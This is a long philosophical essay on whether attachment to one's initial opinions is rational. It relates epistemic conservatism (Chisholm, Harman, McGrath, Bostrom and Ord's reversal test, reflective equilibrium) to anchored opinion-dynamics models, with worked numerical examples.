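The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* begins with the observation that people often go on believing something after learning that their original evidence for it was bad. Several philosophers have argued that some resistance to changing beliefs is rational. W. V. Quine thought that people revising their beliefs should preserve as many earlier ones as they can while keeping the whole system simple. Roderick Chisholm gave anything we find ourselves believing "some presumption in its favor", unless our other beliefs explicitly contradict it. Lawrence Sklar allowed a person to keep a hypothesis after learning of a rival that fits the evidence equally well. Gilbert Harman held that we may go on fully accepting something until we have a special reason to stop.

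Hamid Vahid distinguishes the conservative principles of Sklar, Harman and Chisholm. Sklar's principle favors a belief the person already holds when the alternatives are equally well supported, and Harman's lets the person keep it without new support. Only Chisholm's principle treats holding a belief as a source of justification for it, an idea Sklar rejected as too strong. An anchor gives the initial opinion extra weight, so justifying it requires something like Chisholm's principle.

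In David Christensen's best-known objection to conservatism, a coin lands out of my sight and I decide to believe that it shows tails. My belief is plainly unjustified, although I hold it and nothing I know contradicts it. Christensen contrasts this with my belief that India has more people than the United States, which I am right to keep even though I have forgotten where I learned it. He explains the difference by my background beliefs, such as that my source was reliable and that nobody has ever contradicted me. Vahid replies that the cases are not parallel, because I never had any evidence about the coin, while in the India case I have forgotten only who told me. That criticism of the comparison is fair, but it hardly helps the conservative, because if I still have enough evidence about India, my belief needs no support from the fact that I hold it.

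McCain (2008), in *The virtues of epistemic conservatism*, defends a version designed to escape such objections. Holding a belief still gives it some justification, but a person loses this justification if she has better reasons for the opposite belief, or if her reasons on both sides are equally good and the opposite belief fits the rest of what she believes at least as well. The coin belief loses its justification because heads would fit just as well as tails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a person's belief is justified now depends mostly on evidence and coherence, rather than on her already holding it.

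### Four ways of resisting change

Suppose Dana gives 10 per cent of her charitable donations to animal causes and thinks that this share is right. Every month she meets considerations that would lead her to 50 per cent if she had no view already. Four kinds of conservatism would affect her as follows:

| How Dana resists change | After 1 month | After 5 | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
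| She changes only for a strong enough reason, and finds this one strong enough | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| She changes only for a strong enough reason, and finds this one too weak | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| She gives her present view a weight of 0.8 | 18 | 37 | 49.5 | 50 |
| She gives her first view a weight of 0.2 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| She moves by at most 2 points a month | 12 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Only the weight on Dana's first view represents attachment to an initial opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen sense. With this weight, she moves 32 points in the first month, much further than she would with a weight on her present view or a limit on step size, but she never gets closer than 8 points to 50.

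The philosophers' principles correspond to the other rows, and none of them gives special standing to a person's initial view. Harman's sets a threshold for change. Chisholm's presumption, like self-weight, favours whatever a person believes now, so the favoured view changes when her beliefs do. Quine's advice to preserve earlier beliefs keeps each revision small, but many small revisions can eventually replace all of those beliefs.

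To get from conservatism to an anchor, one therefore has to add premises. The full argument might run:

1. Holding a value gives a person a reason to keep it.
2. Reflecting on the value does not use this reason up.
3. The reason belongs to the view she held first, and not to the one she holds now.
4. Its strength is constant, and it combines with her other reasons by averaging.

### Whether holding a value is a reason to keep it

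Critics of conservatism object that it lets people create justification from nothing. Someone with equal evidence for two hypotheses should suspend judgment, but under Chisholm's principle he could apparently pick one and thereby become justified in believing it. Anchors create the same problem. Suppose a man filling in a questionnaire has no idea how much the interests of people in the distant future should count, and he writes 30 out of 100. If he then reflects with an anchor weight of 0.2, that arbitrary 30 will always make up at least a fifth of his view.

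McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, answers this objection by allowing more things to defeat a belief. A person has no right to keep a belief if ordinary thought about what she already has in mind would show her that she formed it badly. Someone who bets on red because black has come up five times still remembers his reasoning, and he could see that it is bad. The man with the questionnaire could likewise see that he had no basis for writing 30. This is a good reply, but it means that anyone whose first answer was a guess has no right to stay attached to it.

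Christensen also objects that conservatism is partial, since it favours certain beliefs because they are mine. He imagines an amateur who meets an expert on fish and owns a device that would replace one of his beliefs about fish with hers wherever they disagree. Surely he should use it. McGrath agrees, but thinks this is a good way to become better informed and does not show that the amateur's present beliefs were irrational. In reply to the charge of partiality, McGrath suggests that the presumption covers beliefs in general, since we may normally assume that people form and maintain them well. But then it also covers other people's beliefs and every belief I have held since my first one, so it no longer favours my starting view over them.

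Values may also be more like preferences than beliefs, and the question is then whether it is rational to prefer what one already has. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that if all our reasons come from our desires, nobody can show such a preference to be irrational. More information would often leave the preference in place, and calling it arbitrary assumes a standard of good reasons that does not depend on desire. On this view, a person may stay attached to her first values but is given no reason to, because someone who drops his without regret makes no mistake either.

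### Whether reflection uses the reason up

Harman's principle applies most naturally to beliefs that nobody is examining. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Abelard Podgorski has developed this idea into what he calls dynamic conservatism. He thinks a person need not consider a question until she has a positive reason to, such as better evidence or a decision that depends on the answer. Until then she may keep her belief, even if her evidence no longer supports it. Once she considers the question, the fact that she already holds the belief does not help justify keeping it.

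In the model, such a person has a susceptibility of 0 until she opens the question and has no anchor afterwards. Since reflection on values consists of opening such questions, dynamic conservatism does not support an anchor that keeps influencing her opinion throughout the reflection.

A conservative can reply that some reasons still hold after we examine them. A promise binds me even after I have thought hard about whether to keep it, and I do not need to renew it. If holding a value is a kind of commitment, it might also still bind me after reflection. But people make promises to somebody, who can usually release them, and it is unclear who Dana would be letting down if she stopped keeping her donations near 10 per cent. The analogy is more convincing for people who have built a marriage or a career around a value, since others now rely on them to keep it.

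### Converts and forgotten views

Suppose a man grew up believing that wives should obey their husbands, scored as 0, and in a single evening came to believe in full equality, scored as 100. Everyone he listens to is also at 100. If he has an anchor weight of 0.1 and otherwise attends only to other people, he falls back to 90 and stays there. If he instead gives 80 per cent of his remaining attention to his own current opinion and 20 per cent to other people's, he falls to 90, then to 83, and eventually to 64.

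The second result is especially hard to defend. Self-weight strengthens attachment to the initial opinion, so the more the man trusts his present judgment, the closer he moves to the view he has rejected. All his friends agree with him, he has heard no new argument for the old view, and he would be ashamed to find himself returning to it. A conservative who favours present views would tell him to stay at 100.

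Somebody might defend the pull as humility, since he once felt just as sure that wives should obey and so should allow that he may be wrong now. But that doubt treats the old view as evidence, and how much weight the old view deserves depends on how he changed his mind. If he understands what misled him as a boy, the old view is weak evidence. The model may still describe him correctly, because an upbringing can keep influencing a person's opinions long after he has stopped regarding it as a reason to hold them.

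Earlier views sometimes deserve lasting weight. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, considers people who can learn less from their current evidence about their position in the world than they could from their earlier evidence. He argues that they should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, since dropping those beliefs would foreseeably make their views less accurate. A walker who passes a signpost and then enters thick fog should go on believing what she read. A nurse who formed her view at patients' bedsides about when doctors should stop treatment may similarly have seen something that she can no longer recover years later in an office. But this argument favours the view she formed when she was best placed to judge, and people usually know least at the start of a long reflection.

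The two ideas differ most clearly in cases of forgetting. Conservatism appeals to philosophers partly because people keep beliefs after losing track of the evidence. In McGrath's example, your six-year-old son once told you that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, and you believed him. The claim is false and you had a poor reason to accept it, but you have forgotten where you heard it. McGrath argues that you are now rational to keep the belief, because you can't distinguish it from what you know about history.

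He contrasts this with preservationism, according to which a memory belief is normally rational only if the person originally formed it rationally. Like an anchor, preservationism makes the past matter, but only through how well the person formed a belief she still holds. An anchor gives weight to an opinion that she may have abandoned decades ago. If a woman cannot remember what she thought about animals when she was six, she cannot reason from that opinion today. If she finds it in an old diary, she may learn something about herself, but few people would think she must now move a little towards it.

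### A first view that somebody else planted

Suppose a woman grew up in a sect whose leaders drilled her to despise outsiders, and at thirty she learns that this is where her contempt came from. McGrath says that evidence of a belief's bad origin undercuts the reason to keep it, even if it does not show that the belief is false. So the woman should stop giving her first view any weight. The standard model doesn't allow this, because it fixes both her anchor and its weight. If she never learns where her contempt came from, the Hannibal case suggests that she may be rational to keep it, but calling her rational does not recommend the view.

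Anchors also preserve the influence of whoever reaches people first. Take three people who give equal attention to one another's current opinions and to their own, each with a susceptibility of 1/2. A manipulator who shifts one member's initial opinion by 30 points before discussion begins shifts her final opinion by 20 points, each of the other two by 5, and the group's average by 10. A manipulator who shifts only her current opinion once discussion is under way has no lasting effect. Anchoring therefore helps the group resist a later demagogue if its initial opinions were honest, but it preserves a demagogue's influence if he shaped those initial opinions, for example by running the school.

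### Decisive arguments and constant weights

Suppose Omar's support for the death penalty is 80 out of 100, solely because he thinks it deters murder, and he then becomes convinced that it does not. On McCain's conditions, his old view is no longer justified, because he now has better reasons against it. Holtrop, in *Epistemic Conservatism beyond mere belief*, likewise claims a positive status only for beliefs without defeaters, which are reasons that cancel a person's right to hold a belief. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, however, an anchor weight of 0.2 would keep Omar at 16 even if everything he now hears points to 0.

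Omar may have some doubt about the evidence on deterrence, and a small remaining weight on his old view could represent that doubt. But the weight should then depend on the argument he has heard, and be close to zero after a proof that his position contradicts itself and much larger after one clever newspaper column. In the model, the weight is the same in both cases.

Epistemic conservatives have reason to reject constant weights on initial opinions. Critics say that if holding a belief adds to its justification, a person who already has good evidence for a belief could make it even better justified just by adopting it. McCain replies that new support sometimes makes no difference because the support a person already has makes it redundant. This reply implies that the reason to keep a view matters most when other reasons are scarce, and that its effect should shrink as evidence accumulates.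 In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the effect of an initial opinion does not shrink in this way.

Averaging also suits some values better than others. Dana can give 42 per cent to animal causes, but a soldier who believed he must never kill prisoners, and who now hears arguments for killing them, would not be respecting his original view if he killed a fifth fewer. Commitments like his normally limit what a person will consider, which a weighted average cannot represent.

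### The reversal test

Someone who feels strongly attached to a starting view may still doubt that the attachment is a response to anything good about the view. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and so did 58 per cent of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6 per cent in either group chose the other group's combination. Many customers would presumably have preferred that combination if they had been in the other group.

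Bostrom and Ord propose a test for such bias. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to decrease it. If she rejects both changes, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Only a few points on a long scale can be such local peaks, so it would be a coincidence if we were already at one. Their main example is human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise or lower.

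Dana's 10 per cent seems to fail the test, since she would start by rejecting both 5 and 15. She can reply that her own values recommend 10 per cent over both alternatives, a reply that was not available in the case of intelligence. But any set of values, however badly chosen, would pass the test this way. If Dana is reflecting because she thinks her values may be mistaken, she cannot use them to judge whether they are.

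Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes explain their preference for the present level. Changing it may be costly, as adopting the metric system would be for the United States, or the possible losses may be larger than the possible gains. Such explanations justify caution, but they rarely justify permanent attachment to the present level. A society usually bears the cost of a change once, while the benefits continue afterwards. Risk can be a reason to move slowly and watch what happens. Clarke (2016) argues that there is another way to meet the burden of explanation and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought. They note that it is less informative about large changes, because a wide stretch of the scale is more likely to contain a peak.

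A second version of the test separates anchors from other kinds of conservatism. Suppose overwork makes Dana callous, and she volunteers at an animal shelter to restore her former level of concern. When her workload falls, her concern rises above that level. If she should not now give up the shelter in order to care less, Bostrom and Ord would infer that more concern would have been good for her from the start. They point out that "the status quo" can mean either the old level or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Someone who changes only for a good reason would leave Dana's concern where it is, while an anchor would keep pulling it down. The view that attracts the convert is no longer the status quo in any sense, so his anchor is not even a status quo bias.

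### Loyalty to what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered conservatives a better reply to the test. According to Nebel, Cohen held that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even if we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's ten children and later gives him ten more. Job has no reason to regard this as an even exchange, or to have welcomed it in advance. People also don't want to replace someone they love with a person who has the same qualities and a slightly better temper. A change in either direction may therefore destroy something that deserves protection, which explains how one can reasonably oppose both.

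Nebel says this reason only partly supports those who oppose raising human intelligence, because the benefits might outweigh it. It doesn't support preserving unjust practices, since they are not valuable. It also doesn't apply to arrangements that have no value of their own. For example, if a genie offered to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion, many people would see no reason to prefer the left.

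Cohen's idea concerns loyalty to valuable things, such as cathedrals, friendships and ways of life. It can extend to a person's values if they are part of a way of life worth preserving, but the reason to keep them then depends on their being valuable and still existing. Nebel discusses Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed, and came to prefer being a great painter. If she now discovers that she could succeed as a dancer, her identity as a painter gives her some reason, perhaps a weak one, to go on painting. An anchor to her first ambition would instead pull her towards dancing.

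The model therefore captures Cohen's conservatism only for people who have not yet changed their views. For them, an anchor can represent a moderate reason to compromise where compromise is possible, such as over how much of a budget to spend on an old theatre. Where a compromise would destroy what is valued, as with a medieval wall across the route of a new road, his principle calls for a threshold, so that the wall stays unless the gain from removing it is large enough.

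### Being argued into something one step at a time

People often distrust a chain of arguments when they can see where it leads. Nebel describes such a chain from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A very long life that includes two years of excruciating torture seems better than an equally long one with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of still milder torture. After enough steps, the pain is very mild but lasts a very long time. Each step looks right, yet most people would much prefer the mild pain to the two years of torture.

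Someone who only limits the size of each change has no defence against such a chain, because every step is small. A weight on the present view does not help either, since the present view moves with each step. An anchor does help. Suppose a persuader always argues for a position 5 points above the one Dana holds at the time, and she has no other attachment. She starts at 10 and reaches 100 after 18 steps. With an anchor weight of 0.2, she approaches 30 and never passes it. In general, if the persuader stays d points ahead, the furthest she can move from her first view is

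dλ/(1 − λ)

where λ is her susceptibility, here 0.8. The limit grows with the size of the steps, so a persuader who stays 20 points ahead can take her to 90. If she also refuses to consider any position more than 5 points from her present one, the first limit holds whatever the persuader tries. Neither rule on its own could guarantee that.

This may be the best argument for an anchor, but the limit applies to good chains as well. A slave owner in 1750 might have come to support abolition through a series of small, correct steps, and an anchor would have stopped him partway. Giving his first view a veto would have been worse, since he would probably have used it at once. Roger White, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes where this kind of caution leads. Someone who judges by their present view would conclude that any change of mind would take them into error, and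 so that they had better avoid anything that might persuade them.

A person can get much of the protection without giving the first view any weight. Temkin's chain looks suspicious once we compare its last member directly with its first. Dana could record her starting view and, every few years, ask whether the total change since then still makes sense to her. If it does not, one of the steps was probably wrong. For a few acts, such as torture, she may also want a veto that no argument can remove in a single sitting.

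### Initial commitments in reflective equilibrium

In moral philosophy, the closest counterpart to the Friedkin–Johnsen model's attachment to initial opinions is the faithfulness measure in a computer model of reflective equilibrium. In reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named, a person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and adjusts both until they fit together. The model used in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) scores each combination of commitments and principles on three measures. Account (weight 0.55) measures how well the commitments match what the principles imply. Systematicity (0.35) rewards principles that imply a lot from few assumptions. Faithfulness (0.10) measures how close the current commitments are to the initial ones.

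In one example, a person starts by believing that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that one must not kill one person to save five implies the beliefs about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the belief about diverting the trolley. The process ends with the person adopting the principle and reversing that belief.

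The abandoned belief leaves no trace in the final commitments, which match the principle exactly. Faithfulness is a continuing reason to stay near the start, but it is weighed together with the other two measures to find the best combination. Since it can change a score by at most 0.10, it cannot preserve an initial commitment if some alternative does better by more than that on the other two. On a continuous scale with squared penalties, like the one Bindel and colleagues use, even a weak attachment moves the result a little. When commitments are yes-or-no, a weak attachment usually changes nothing and occasionally settles a close decision. This avoids the problem with decisive arguments. However, Freivogel chose the three weights for how reliably they led to full equilibria, so the figure of 0.10 is not an estimate of how much initial commitments should count.

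Defenders of faithfulness say that credible initial commitments help to justify the result, and that a person who drifts too far from them has changed the subject. If someone begins by asking what justice requires and ends with principles that don't apply to any of the cases that worried her, she may have answered a different question. This is a good reason to give the first view a special role, since only that view fixes what the question was. But staying on the subject requires only a minimum overlap with the initial commitments, not a pull towards each of them, so she could still give up any single commitment.

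Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, because differences in people's initial views persist after reflection. But people can also continue to disagree without any attachment to their initial views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulate people who refine a rule as new cases come up. When a case conflicts with the rule, they may ignore their intuition, put the case aside, change the rule, or tolerate more exceptions. Even people with the same intuitions and initial rules can reach different equilibria, because they resolve these conflicts differently.

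## What happens when the starting view is updated

Someone who converts to a belief in equality slides back towards the belief he rejected because his starting view stayed the same when he changed his mind. If he had made equality his new starting view, nothing would pull him back. Likewise, people who are attached to their starting views and influence one another disagree permanently only if those starting views never change.

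### A chain of discussions

Long debates rarely happen in one sitting. A committee argues until its members' positions settle, then meets again months later, and by then the members may regard those positions as simply what they think. Tian and Wang (2016), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, study such sequences. In what later papers call the concatenated Friedkin–Johnsen model, each discussion runs to equilibrium, and everyone's final opinion becomes their anchor in the next. V turns the anchors of one discussion into its final opinions, so after s discussions the opinions are

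x(s) = Vˢu

For two people with a susceptibility of 0.5 who listen only to each other, each discussion leaves a third of the gap. A gap of 1 shrinks to 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27, and after five discussions it is about 0.004. Ann, Ben and Cara, each with a susceptibility of 1/2, also come together:

| After | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 120.0 | 110.0 |
| 1 discussion | 76.4 | 109.2 | 109.7 |
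| 2 | 85.7 | 104.3 | 107.9 |
| 3 | 91.1 | 102.0 | 105.9 |
| 5 | 96.4 | 100.4 | 103.0 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.4 |

The chain is itself a DeGroot model in which V replaces W and each round is a whole discussion. If everyone has an anchor but can still be moved, and everyone influences everyone else at least indirectly, every entry of V is positive, so the extremes move inwards after every discussion. Anchors now delay agreement without preventing it, as self-weight does.

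The gap still closes if the anchors move only part of the way. Suppose the two people shift their anchors by a tenth of the distance to their final opinions after each discussion. The gap then shrinks by about 7 per cent each time, and 3 per cent of it is left after 50 discussions.

Tian and Wang also give an exact condition for agreement. They assume that nobody is immovable and that every set of people who listen only to one another includes someone with an anchor. The chain then ends in consensus from any starting point exactly when at least one anchored person influences all the other anchored people, directly or through intermediaries. They conclude that recurring issues lead to consensus, and they cite evidence that people who share experiences come to hold similar beliefs.

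Their reason for updating the starting view is path dependence, the idea that past decisions constrain later ones even after circumstances have changed. For example, American railways have a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches because English builders brought it with them. Those builders had taken it from tramways whose makers used wagon-building tools. The example shows why people might carry a decision over from one issue to the next, but it illustrates convergence poorly because the gauge never changed.

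Bernardo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations*, apply the chain to the decade of talks that produced the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, modelling each meeting as one Friedkin–Johnsen discussion. The model suits these talks because governments tend to begin a meeting from where the last one ended. But the talks were already known to have succeeded, so the case is weak evidence of how often such chains end in agreement.

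Wang, Bernardo and colleagues find conditions for consensus when both the participants and their firmness change from one issue to the next. *A social power game for the concatenated opinion dynamics with stubborn agents* (Wang, 2023) gives one such condition. The group reaches consensus if, in infinitely many discussions, some person's starting view affects everyone's final view, though not necessarily the same person each time, and the positive weights in V do not approach zero.

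### Whose first view survives

When a chain ends in consensus, Razaq and Altafini show that the weight of person i's first view is proportional to

zᵢ(1 − λᵢ)/λᵢ

where zᵢ is the person's social power under plain averaging. If everyone is equally susceptible, the second factor is the same for all and makes no difference, which is why Ann, Ben and Cara approach the same 100 km/h that they would reach without anchors. Suppose instead that Ben's anchor weight is 0.8 while the other two keep 0.5. His factor rises from 1 to 4, his share of the consensus rises from 3/7 to 3/4, and the group ends at about 111. In a single discussion, firmness mostly protects a person's own opinion, but over a chain it also determines what everybody else will think.

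The outcome also depends on when people update their starting views. If they re-anchor after every round instead of waiting for opinions to settle, their anchor always equals their current opinion, and the rule becomes plain averaging with extra self-weight. Each first view then has a weight proportional to zᵢ/λᵢ. With Ben at 0.8, the group would end at about 108.

Updating the starting view has no effect on someone who never moves. As in plain averaging, one such person eventually brings everyone else to their view, and two with different views make consensus impossible. Suppose Ann stays at 60 and Cara at 110, while Ben starts at 120, has an anchor weight of 1/2 and gives equal weight to all three current opinions. He ends the first three discussions at 106, 97.6 and 92.6, and approaches 85, the midpoint between Ann and Cara. With a fixed anchor, he would have stayed at 106. With re-anchoring,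 his first view has no effect on where he finally settles.

*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) describes a model in which people meet at random and some, such as party leaders or media outlets, never change their opinions. If these fixed opinions differ, everyone else's opinions keep fluctuating and never reach consensus.

### Growing firmer after losing a vote

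People may also become more stubborn as a dispute goes on. In *Achieving consensus in networks of increasingly stubborn voters*, Ohlin, Bencherki and Tegling (2024) add a vote after each discussion and take the median opinion as its result. The further a person's opinion is from that result, the more their anchor weight rises before the next discussion.

In the simplest case, two people give equal weight to both current opinions, and each discussion multiplies the gap between the opinions by the anchor weight, which is one minus their susceptibility. Whether the gap closes depends on how quickly their susceptibilities fall. If these are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive discussions, the gap shrinks to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of its original size, approaching zero. If they fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never drops below half its original size, however often the two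 people meet.

Ohlin and colleagues prove that the pair will agree if

cδ + θ < 1

where θ is their initial anchor weight, δ is each person's initial distance from the median, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a lost vote hardens them. For people who start at 0 and 1 with c = 1, this guarantees agreement if θ is below 0.5. If θ starts at 0.9, the gap settles at about 0.79, whereas a constant anchor weight of 0.9 would eventually have closed it. If people instead become less firm after losing a vote, they reach consensus in any network where everyone influences everyone else. Ohlin and colleagues say they chose a linear rule for hardening partly because they knew of no evidence for a better one.

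*Intransigence or compromise* replaces this gradual hardening with an all-or-nothing rule. Anyone whose opinion is further from the vote than a common threshold refuses to move in the next discussion. Everyone else keeps an ordinary anchor, and people can move between the two groups. The paper proves that opinions always settle if everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, and that the group reaches consensus if the threshold is at least half the initial distance between the extremes. The vote lies between the lowest and highest opinions, so with such a threshold the people at one end or the other are always close enough to it to keep moving inwards. No lower threshold guarantees consensus in every group. If half the members start at 0 and half at 1, the median is 0.5, and with any threshold below 0.5 nobody ever moves.

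The paper's example has five people who give equal weight to all current opinions. One starts at 1 and the other four at 0. Anyone willing to compromise has an anchor weight of 0.1. The group would end at the average, 1/5, without voting, but ends at 5/7 with it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The median starts at 0, so the dissenter refuses to move, and the first discussion pulls the other four up to 9/14, or about 0.64. The dissenter is now 0.36 from the median and starts to compromise. From then on, all five are equally firm and equally influential, so their average stays at (1 + 4 × 9/14)/5 = 5/7, and they converge on it. With a threshold of 0.2, the dissenter would hold out for two discussions and the group would end at about 0.90. Under these rules, a lone dissenter gains by being hard to satisfy. But if people on both sides of the median never compromise, the group stays divided, with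 everyone else in between.

### Anchors that weaken and influence that varies

An anchor can also stay fixed but lose weight during a single discussion. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2024), in *Friedkin-Johnsen Model With Diminishing Competition*, give everyone the same anchor weight and let it change over time. They prove that, in networks where plain averaging produces consensus, the group reaches that same consensus if and only if the anchor weight fades to zero. The speed of fading affects only how long this takes, whereas the speed of hardening between discussions can determine whether people agree at all.

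If two people start at 0 and 1 and give equal weight to both current opinions, their average stays at 0.5, and the gap between them after each round equals the weight that both put on their initial opinions in that round. If that weight halves every round, so does the gap. If it falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap is still 0.01 after 99 rounds. If it levels off at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 remains permanently.

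When anchors fade unequally, the group may end at a different opinion. If B's anchor weight is always four times A's and both fade in proportion to 1/t, the two people end at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Both weights have faded to zero by then, but B's larger weight has already pulled the shared opinion closer to B's starting view.

Ballotta and colleagues doubt that people forget their initial opinions in this way. They study networks of machines, some of which may be sending false data. A machine that stays close to its first reading has time to identify which of the others are reliable, and can reduce its attachment to that reading afterwards. The same policy would suit a newcomer to a political movement who does not yet know which members are honest.

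In *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents*, Proskurnikov, Tempo and colleagues (2017) keep the anchors fixed but let influence weights and susceptibilities vary, so opinions may never settle. Suppose a woman with an anchor at 50 and an anchor weight of 1/2 listens all winter to a brother who never moves from 0, and all summer to a friend who never moves from 100. She ends each winter near 25 and each summer near 75. If she re-anchored at the end of every season, her opinion would still swing, eventually between about 33 and 67 regardless of her original anchor.

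Changing influence can also make a passing opinion persist. In an example from Proskurnikov and colleagues, two people swap roles each round. One returns completely to an anchor while the other copies the opinion that person held in the previous round. An opinion that matches neither anchor can pass back and forth between them for ever. Proskurnikov and colleagues also show that when the influence of such passing opinions dies out, opinions eventually stay within the range of the anchors, and everyone agrees if the anchors are the same. *Stability and Robustness of Time-Varying Opinion Dynamics* (2025) extends this kind of model to groups of people and AI agents. People's weights and susceptibilities vary, while AI agents divide fixed amounts of trust among whichever neighbours are available.

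### Which view to answer to

Irene and Marta both think that 60 months in prison is the right sentence for a serious burglary, but the research they read supports 20 months. Every January each of them reviews the question, giving her baseline a weight of 0.6 and the research a weight of 0.4. Irene's baseline is always her original view, and Marta's is the view she reached the January before.

| After | Irene | Marta |
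|---|---|---|
| 1 review | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 44 | 34 |
| 3 | 44 | 29 |
| 5 | 44 | 23 |
| 10 | 44 | 20 |

Marta ends up agreeing with the research, while Irene stays 24 months away from it, even though both give their baseline the same weight at every review. Someone who saw only the first review would think them equally cautious.

Irene's caution seems to achieve little after the first few years. She has no new objection to the research, and she stays at 44 months because of her attachment to a starting view of 60 that she no longer believes. Her baseline also depends on when she started. If she had begun these reviews at twenty, when she favoured 90 months, she would have settled at 62. A person's "original" view is usually the result of earlier conversations at home and at school, so using it as a baseline requires choosing a date. Marta's baseline matters less, because with steady evidence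 she would end at 20 months wherever she started.

The case for Irene is strongest if the research never changes, because Marta then counts the same studies again every January. The three drivers with different cars and eyesight show the harm this can do. One discussion gives each of them the best estimate of their own safe speed, which for Ann is 78.3 km/h. If they take these estimates as their new starting views and talk again, Ann moves to 87.5 km/h, although she has learned nothing new about the road or her eyes. After enough discussions, all three believe that 96.7 km/h is safe for them. If the question had one right answer for everyone, the same process would correct their excessive attachment to their starting views, provided that no one had too much influence over the group.

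Re-anchoring also removes the anchor's protection against a chain of small persuasions. If a persuader always argues for a position 5 points ahead of a person's current view, an anchor weight of 0.2 keeps her within 20 points of her baseline. But if she makes the position she reaches her new baseline at each review, she can move another 20 points after every review, without limit.

The best rule is probably to move the baseline after learning something new, but not after merely hearing the same people or rereading the same studies. This requires an honest record of why one's view changed. A cruder compromise is to make each new baseline a weighted average of the last conclusion and the original view. If the two people in the first example always give their original views a weight of 0.2 in the new baseline, the gap between them settles at 1/11. The gap would settle at 1/3 if their baselines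 stayed fixed, and would shrink to zero if each new baseline were just the last conclusion.

Updating one's starting view is riskier when the others in the group do not update theirs. Suppose A starts at 0 and begins each later discussion from the opinion A held at the end of the last one, while B always returns to an original view of 1. If both have a susceptibility of 0.5, A ends successive discussions at 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70 and eventually approaches 1. B falls to 0.67 in the first discussion, then climbs back towards 1. A's original view has no lasting influence, even though A and B are equally firm within each discussion.

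## Reflection by one person and on several linked values

Irene and Marta consulted research instead of other people when they reconsidered their views on burglary. Parsegov and colleagues observe that under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, a person who consults nobody never changes her view, whatever her susceptibility. Anyone who uses the model to describe private reflection therefore has to say what takes the place of other people.

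### What a person listens to when she reflects

Philosophers of the self have a similar problem. *Self-trust and self-confidence* notes that self-control, self-deception and bargaining with oneself all need at least two parties, and that there is no clear agreement about who the parties are.

The simplest way to model an argument is to treat it as a group member whose opinion is the argument's conclusion and never changes. This assumes that every argument supports a definite point on the scale, though many only give a reason to go higher or lower. It also assumes that an argument is as convincing on the twentieth reading as on the first, and that the reader never finds a flaw in it.

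The other agents could instead be imagined advisers. A woman might ask herself what her late father would have said. An imagined father can reply and change his mind, so he can have an anchor and a susceptibility like anyone else. But she makes up his opinions, and if she remembers him badly, she may only be attributing her own prejudices to him. When people guess a quantity twice, the second guess tends to share the errors of the first. Imagined advisers tend to share errors too, so their agreement is weak evidence.

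They could also be parts of the self. *Multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* (2014) argues that a person can rationally hold two conceptions of himself at once, such as "me as a person" and "us as a family", and judge differently from each. Suppose a father considering a job abroad has an initial opinion of 1 as an individual and 0 as a member of his family. If each part is influenced only by the other and has a susceptibility of 0.5, their opinions end at 2/3 and 1/3. He is less torn, but the average is still 1/2, and he can't tell from the model whether to take the job.

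Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, point out that people who choose repeatedly between the same two options often fluctuate dramatically within a short time. They analyse one person's choices with methods meant for groups. If a person's views fluctuate like this, the view that becomes the anchor depends partly on when the person was asked.

### Past selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and argues that she should decide by a weighted average of their values. One example is Blandine, who wanted for years to express emotions through music but lost interest two weeks ago and now wants to study particle physics. She receives a university offer and an invitation to join a band on the same day.

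The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own pursuits to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni can reasonably give that hope some weight. Blandine's younger selves likewise gave up time with friends to practise and study, and without them she would have no university place, so she may give their wishes some weight too.

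This defends giving weight to past values, but not in the way that attachment to an initial opinion does. Pettigrew's reasons for giving weight to a past self include the sacrifices it made and how many memories, beliefs and values it shares with the present self. A person usually shares least with her earliest self. Pettigrew's average also determines only what Blandine should do and leaves her present values unchanged, whereas in the Friedkin–Johnsen model the average becomes her new view. Pettigrew adds that if values were beliefs about what is objectively good, past ones would normally deserve no extra weight, because present ones would already reflect them.

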